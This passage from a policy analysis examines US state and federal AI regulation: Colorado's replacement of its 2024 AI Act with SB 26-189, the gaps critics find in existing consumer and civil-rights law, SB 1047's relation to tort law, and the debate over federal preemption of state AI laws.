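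All four cases ended in settlements, so they show what enforcers are willing to allege and what companies will accept to end an investigation, but not what a court would decide. The cases against Pieces, DoNotPay and Rytr were about public claims or products, while the discrimination alleged against Earnest was inside its lending models. If there are few cases like Earnest's, existing law may be deterring discrimination, or attorneys general may not be finding it. We can't tell which from the number of cases.

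### Colorado's repeal

Colorado's SB 24-205 was designed to find discrimination before anyone complained, but state officials soon had doubts about it. In June 2024, a month after signing it, Governor Jared Polis joined other officials in promising to revise it. A legislative task force reported in February 2025 that its members firmly disagreed on several central points, including the duty of care and the exemption for small businesses. That May, with the act still unamended, Polis and several other Democrats asked the General Assembly to postpone it until January 2027. One of them was Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce it. According to a GLACIS compliance guide (2026), Polis signed a bill in August 2025 that delayed the act's start from February to June 30, 2026.

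A working group convened by the governor drafted a replacement for Colorado's AI Act. DCI Consulting's *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act* describes the draft as a move away from the European Union's approach and toward the disclosure rules in state privacy laws.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Weiser to block the 2024 act, arguing, among other things, that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reported. The US Justice Department joined the suit about two weeks later and claimed that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. This was the Trump administration's first court challenge to a state's AI regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks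 Injunction*. Weiser joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, and on April 27 the court temporarily stayed enforcement, according to a case summary by Gibson (2026), *xAI v. Weiser*. The court did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

Senator Robert Rodriguez, who had also sponsored the 2024 act, introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, four days after the court's order. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The lawsuit may explain the hurry, but state officials had already been trying to get a different law for nearly two years.

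The new act regulates "automated decision-making technology", which means software that processes personal data and produces a score, ranking, recommendation or other output to help someone make a decision about a person. Its duties apply when the output materially influences a consequential decision. The list of consequential decisions is much as before, though it no longer includes legal services. The duties changed more:

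| Duty or rule | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Risk-management program and yearly impact assessment | Most deployers | Dropped |
| Telling the attorney general about discrimination | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Documentation from developer to deployer | Included tests for discrimination | Intended uses, training data, known limitations, instructions |
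| Notice that the business uses AI | Before the decision | At the point of interaction |
| Explanation after a decision against someone | Principal reasons and AI's part | Plain-language account of the technology's role, within 30 days |
| Correction of data and human review | Review where technically feasible | On request |
| Record-keeping | Mainly impact assessments | At least three years, for developers and deployers |
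| Chance to fix a violation | Defense if the company found it and fixed it | 60 days after the attorney general's notice, until 2030 |

Under SB 26-189, the attorney general is still the only enforcer, and a violation still counts as a deceptive trade practice. The law also changes lawsuits under older discrimination laws. It sets out how courts divide fault between a developer and a deployer, and it voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discriminatory use of the technology, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). If a hiring tool is biased, the employer that bought it and the vendor may therefore each find it harder to shift the whole cost to the other.

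Small organizations and nonprofits must also comply, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC*. The 2024 act exempted small businesses, but mainly from the program and impact assessments that have now been removed. Ball's dentist could try a new model without first writing an impact assessment. The act would cover her pricing software only if the prices were reasonably likely to have a serious effect on patients' access to care, and she would then owe those patients notices and explanations.

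### The draft rules and enforcement in December 2026

The new act left important details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules before January 1, 2027. His first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. Under that draft, a business couldn't explain a refusal by citing its "internal standards or policies", but it could cite the applicant's credit score and length of employment. If it relied on a risk score, it would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. One example is a tenant charged double the usual deposit because software rated her likelihood of damaging the property at 82 out of 100.

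A revised draft in October addressed Ball's complaint that, under the 2024 act, nobody could tell when AI had played a large enough part in a decision. The rules would presume that AI had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the decision was consistent with it. A business could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its employee had independently reviewed substantial information. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A loan officer who studies the file and happens to agree with the software would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often the more accurate the software was. The objection is reasonable, but without some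 presumption a lender could have an employee glance at every score and then claim that the employee had decided independently.

Crenshaw also asks for at least twelve months to comply once the rules are final. Weiser's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and Crenshaw notes that this promise would not bind the office later. Consumer groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), have asked for stronger rules.

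As of early December 2026, no Colorado business has had to comply with either act. The 2024 act never took effect. The main duties in SB 26-189 begin on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) raises the possibility that xAI's lawsuit will delay them. Even without a delay, the 60-day notice period makes a lawsuit over a fixable violation unlikely before March.

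### Two readings of the repeal

Opponents of the 2024 act can say that Colorado abandoned an unworkable law. The governor and the attorney general both wanted to change it, legislators postponed it, and the replacement drops every reference to algorithmic discrimination. GLACIS concludes that the old framework was superseded "outright rather than refined." Thierer's description of Colorado as a cautionary tale looks stronger since the repeal. But this evidence is about whether the act could survive politically. Nobody measured what impact assessments cost Colorado businesses or how much discrimination they uncovered, because no business had to do one under the act.

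The other reading appears in the title of PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026). Legislators voted by large majorities to keep AI-specific duties rather than repeal the 2024 act and rely on the Consumer Protection Act and civil-rights law alone, the option Thierer would have preferred. In the same session they passed a chatbot law. It requires operators to estimate users' ages, tell users that they are talking to a machine, and have procedures for users at risk of suicide, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

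The second reading seems closer to what Colorado did, though Ball was right about which duties would be hardest to defend. The state stopped requiring companies to prevent discrimination but kept the duties that help people notice it. A rejected job applicant should now learn that software was involved and be able to ask for a human review, which gives her a better chance of using the older laws. She still won't learn how the software treated the other applicants, and a disparate-impact case depends on that comparison.

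## Which harms do critics say existing law misses, and how do its defenders answer?

A rejected applicant's inability to compare herself with others is one gap in existing law. In *Are Existing Consumer Protections Enough for AI?*, Babwah Brennen, Frazier and Vinals Musquera (2025) surveyed state and federal law on housing, employment, insurance, lending and information to look for more gaps. The gaps they found are hard to dismiss as the work of opponents, because Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, sympathizes with the defenders. Six months earlier, while he was also a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, where Chilson works, he had argued for relying on existing law.

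### Gaps in five fields

Existing law is strongest against discrimination in housing and employment. The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords to discriminate, whatever tool they use, and the Supreme Court has held that the Act covers disparate impact. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers intentional discrimination and disparate impact in employment, and other federal laws protect disabled and older workers. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. That probably means fewer federal cases, but an executive order can't change a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

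Rent-setting software is harder to address under existing law. If many local landlords follow the same program's advice, rents may rise as they would under a price-fixing deal. The Biden administration estimated that this cost tenants in the affected apartments an average of $70 a month, or about $3.8 billion in total in 2023. But antitrust law usually requires proof of an agreement, and these landlords may never have spoken to each other. The Justice Department and several states have sued anyway, and cities including San Francisco and Philadelphia have passed ordinances against software that uses competitors' private data.

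Babwah Brennen and colleagues find wider gaps in insurance. Every state forbids insurers to discriminate by race, religion or national origin, but most don't forbid proxy discrimination, in which an insurer uses other data that predict the forbidden characteristic. For example, an insurer that can't use a customer's religion might still use shopping records that reveal it. Most of these laws also cover only intentional discrimination, and a model may learn to discriminate from its data without anyone intending it. Exceptions include a 2021 Colorado law on insurers and the Affordable Care Act's rules for health insurers.

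As of September 2025, no state or federal law required insurers to test their AI models for accuracy. About half the states had adopted a model bulletin that makes insurers disclose their use of AI to regulators, but no state made them tell customers. People can usually appeal a denied claim, but they have no such right when a faulty model sets their premium too high, and they may never find out that it did. Colorado's SB 24-205 would not have required accuracy testing, because the testing it dealt with was for discrimination.

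New statutes could do less about false information. The First Amendment protects most false speech, except for categories such as fraud and defamation, and in 2024 a federal judge blocked California's ban on election deepfakes. Narrower laws have a better chance of surviving in court. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including deepfakes, without their consent in order to harm them. Its passage suggests that Congress did not think older laws dealt with deepfakes well enough.

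In lending, the older laws clearly apply to AI, but statutes against unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP) are "typically reactive" and don't require lenders to audit their models or disclose their data.

### One rejected loan application

Suppose an online lender in Colorado trains a model on its past loans. (The lender and its figures are imaginary.) In those loans, people who applied after midnight defaulted slightly more often, so the model gives late applicants lower scores. In this lender's market, Latino applicants are more likely to work night shifts and therefore to apply late. Each year 1,000 white and 1,000 Latino people apply, with similar incomes and debts. The model approves 700 of the white applicants and 560 of the Latino ones. Without the time of day, it would approve 690 white and 650 Latino applicants and predict defaults almost as well, but nobody at the lender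 has made that comparison.

Elena applies for a loan at 1 a.m. after a hospital shift, and the lender turns her down. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to specific reasons. If the hour counted heavily against her, the lender's letter should say so, but she would have little reason to connect it with her ethnicity and couldn't check approval rates by ethnicity. The lender may not have those rates either, because federal rules generally stop lenders from asking about ethnicity except for mortgages. An investigator would have to estimate applicants' ethnicity from their surnames and addresses.

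If Elena complains anyway, the attorney general could try a UDAP case. Deception is a poor fit unless the lender advertised its model as fair or gave her false reasons. Unfairness fits better, because applicants who have to borrow elsewhere at higher rates suffer an injury, and they can't avoid it if they don't know that the time of day matters. The lender would argue that the model keeps rates low for everyone, and the attorney general would answer that the model works almost as well without the time of day.

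But Colorado's general ban covers only knowing or reckless conduct, so a lender that never tested its model can say it didn't know. The attorney general could reply that failing to test was itself reckless. Massachusetts made a similar argument against the student-loan company Earnest about testing, but no judge ruled on it.

The AG could also sue under credit-discrimination law. Nobody chose the time of day because of anyone's ethnicity, so a case based on intent would fail. In a disparate-impact case, the AG would first have to show that the time of day causes the difference in approvals. The lender could then defend using it as a business need, but the AG could still win by showing that a less discriminatory model meets the same need. The 90 additional Latino approvals would be strong evidence. But lawyers dispute whether the federal credit statute allows disparate-impact claims at all,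 so state law may be a safer basis.

Under SB 24-205, the lender would have had to tell Elena beforehand that AI would play a part in the decision, and to assess the risk of discrimination every year. A competent assessment would probably have found the problem before she applied, and the lender would then have had 90 days to report it to the attorney general. But a lender that did not try to estimate applicants' ethnicity could have completed an assessment and still missed the problem. The act's right to correct wrong data would not have helped Elena, because the lender's data about her was accurate.

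Frazier (2025), in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?*, admits that many attorney general offices lack technical expertise and that their complaint systems are confusing, but he wants legislators to fix those problems instead of designing new rules. He takes the Texas settlement with Pieces as a sign that very specific AI laws are probably unnecessary. More expertise would help an attorney general who was already investigating Elena's lender. An easier complaint form would help Elena less, because she doesn't know she has anything to complain about.

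### Would a duty to test cost more than it reveals?

Ball replies that preventive duties cost more than they save. In the example, 90 Latino applicants lose a loan each year because of the time of day. If each pays $400 more to borrow elsewhere, the harm is $36,000 a year. By the European estimate Ball cites, compliance would cost a firm that spends $200,000 a year on AI at most $34,000. The duty would therefore roughly pay for itself if every lender had such a flaw and every assessment found it. If only one lender in ten had the flaw, ten lenders would spend up to $340,000 a year to prevent $36,000 of harm.

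Other assumptions favor the duty. A large lender with the same flaw would hurt far more people, and its compliance costs probably wouldn't rise in proportion. The $400 also leaves out whatever value we place on equal treatment. But the answer depends heavily on how many lenders have a flaw like this one, and nobody knows that.

An analyst with the lender's records could probably compare approval rates with and without each input in a few days, so the most useful part of an assessment may also be one of the cheapest. Much of the cost of SB 24-205 would have come from other things, such as the risk-management program and uncertainty about which systems the act covered. Ball's objection is therefore fairly strong against the whole act but weak against a simple duty to test models used to decide on loans. He nearly concedes this in his example of the bank.

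### Was SB 1047 redundant?

None of this helps much with catastrophic harm. Babwah Brennen and colleagues say that using AI to devise chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons is "beyond the scope of consumer protection", and Ball doesn't claim otherwise. That leaves tort law, which SB 1047's supporters also relied on. When opponents warned that the bill would expose developers to ruinous liability, supporters said that it mostly clarified a duty of reasonable care that tort law already imposed. This raises the question of why the bill was needed if the duty already existed.

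Suppose criminals steal an advanced model from a developer's poorly secured servers and use it to shut down a regional power grid, causing $2 billion in losses. To win a negligence suit, the victims must first persuade a court that the developer owed them a duty of care even though someone else committed the crime. Courts sometimes accept this when the crime was foreseeable, but they have hardly begun to consider it for AI developers. Shops that lost only a day's sales might recover nothing, because their loss is purely financial. And if the developer has only $300 million, the victims can't collect the full $2 billion from it even if they win.

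SB 1047 would have removed some of the doubt about the duty, at least in a suit by the attorney general. It would not have given the developer more money to pay victims or given victims a new right to sue. Its main advantage would have been letting the attorney general sue over missing safeguards while the grid was still running.

So the bill was partly redundant if courts would have recognized the duty anyway, but it was still useful because it applied the duty earlier. Supporters who said it mostly clarified existing law understated how much it added, since tort law has no general counterpart to its yearly audits, shutdown requirement or 72-hour incident reports. Opponents who think tort law already deals with catastrophic risk accept that a developer may have to pay for careless safeguards, so they can't easily call the same standard ruinous when it appears in a statute. Ball avoids this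 contradiction because he objects to the negligence standard in both tort law and statute.

### The attorneys general and the federal moratorium

State attorneys general say they can already act against harmful uses of AI, and lawyers who advise companies agree. The law firm Troutman (2026) writes that state regulators "need not wait for bespoke legislation". Yet in May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to reject a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which suggests that their existing powers don't cover everything.

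A second letter followed on November 25, 2025, when President Trump was pressing Congress to try again. *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, a release from the National Association of Attorneys General, lists signatories from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. They warned that blocking state laws without a national standard "risks disastrous consequences", according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (December 2025). The laws they wanted to protect included rules on deepfakes, on disclosing when people are dealing with AI, and on algorithmic rent-setting, an area where the Lawfare survey also found existing law uncertain.

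Their position is consistent if existing law covers many harms but not all of them. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who helped draft the moratorium, pointed out that they also have an institutional interest in keeping their powers. He called part of their argument "spurious". In Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025), he said the drafters had exempted broad consumer-protection laws, so states could still enforce their rules on deceptive business practices as long as those rules didn't specifically target AI.

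At a House hearing that week, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified that traditional consumer-protection law can't address every AI-specific harm. She gave the example of Amazon, which had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa speakers and cited their value for developing AI. The example partly undercuts her point, because the FTC settled that case under an existing law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. But that law is a specific privacy statute, so the case doesn't show that a general ban on deception would have been enough.

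Obernolte's reply depended on what "generally applicable" means. According to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, the House text exempted a requirement under a generally applicable law if the state imposed it in the same manner on other systems. *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (Bullock 2025) argues that experts disagree about what the phrase means and that courts have offered little help. Bullock's example is Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from unauthorized copies of their voices. The act applies to any technology, but legislators plainly passed it because of AI.

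The Senate then made the exemption less certain. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, analyzed an amended late-June version that shortened the ban to five years but denied the exemption to laws that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. They thought some general laws, such as those on data protection, might lose their exemption, and that companies could probably sue to block enforcement.

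Under either version, a state could almost certainly have sued a company for lying about its chatbot. The case against Elena's lender is less clear. The attorney general would be suing under a general law, but if the state argued that the lender should have tested its model, the lender could reply that this burden falls mainly on businesses that use algorithms. Obernolte was right about the ordinary cases but too confident about the harder ones. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, so no court had to decide.

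Obernolte has since said that the moratorium was "very misunderstood". He told a policy conference in February 2026 that the federal government should go first and define what states may regulate, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). In June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom explained in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) that the bill would, for three years, preempt state rules aimed specifically at AI model development, but not generally applicable laws or rules on how businesses deploy and use AI.

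Under that wording, most of the duties in Colorado's SB 26-189 would probably survive because they concern the use of AI in decisions, but California's SB 53 probably would not. The draft would therefore leave in place much of the state patchwork that Thierer objects to.

Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). So even a leading advocate of preemption sees a need for new preventive duties on the most advanced models. But Congress was slow to act. By mid-September members had introduced dozens of AI bills, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. By then, some House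 Democrats were asking the Speaker to delay a recess until Congress passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

### TechFreedom's objection to state consumer law

TechFreedom questions even general consumer-protection law, which most people in this dispute treat as acceptable to everyone. Szóka, Sayyed and Jung (2025), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, told the Justice Department that state laws against unfair and deceptive acts and practices (UDAP) could themselves become a burdensome patchwork. Thirty states and the District of Columbia tell their courts to follow federal interpretations of the FTC Act. Courts in only five of the other twenty states have treated the federal cases as persuasive. Every state also lets private individuals sue, which the FTC Act does not, and most offer additional remedies such as triple or punitive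 damages.

These differences are old, but TechFreedom thinks generative AI makes them matter more. Section 230, a federal law from 1996, has shielded most online services from consumer-protection claims over what their users post. Szóka and colleagues argue that it doesn't cover chatbots, because they help create the content. AI companies may therefore face all fifty versions of UDAP law, which social networks mostly haven't.

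TechFreedom wants Congress to stop states from applying their own consumer-protection laws to AI services, at least the large or nationwide ones, and instead let state attorneys general enforce the federal law in federal court. An attorney general would have to give the FTC 30 days' notice, and the FTC could take over the case. States generally couldn't seek civil penalties over new practices. TechFreedom borrows much of this from a 2015 Obama administration draft on privacy, but that draft left states' general consumer-protection laws in place.

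The objection is especially serious for Thierer, who opposes state AI laws partly because they differ, yet relies on other state laws that also differ to deal with the harms. He could answer that companies selling cars or mattresses nationwide have coped with fifty UDAP statutes for decades, but that would also weaken the patchwork argument against new AI laws. California's privacy regulator, the CPPA, makes a related point about privacy, calling fears of a patchwork "overstated" because states build on each other's laws.

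TechFreedom's plan would give companies more consistent rules, but it would also make consumers everywhere depend more on the FTC. The commission's reversal over Rytr shows how far its view of the same facts can change after an election. Under the present system, a state that disagreed with the commission could bring a case under its own law.
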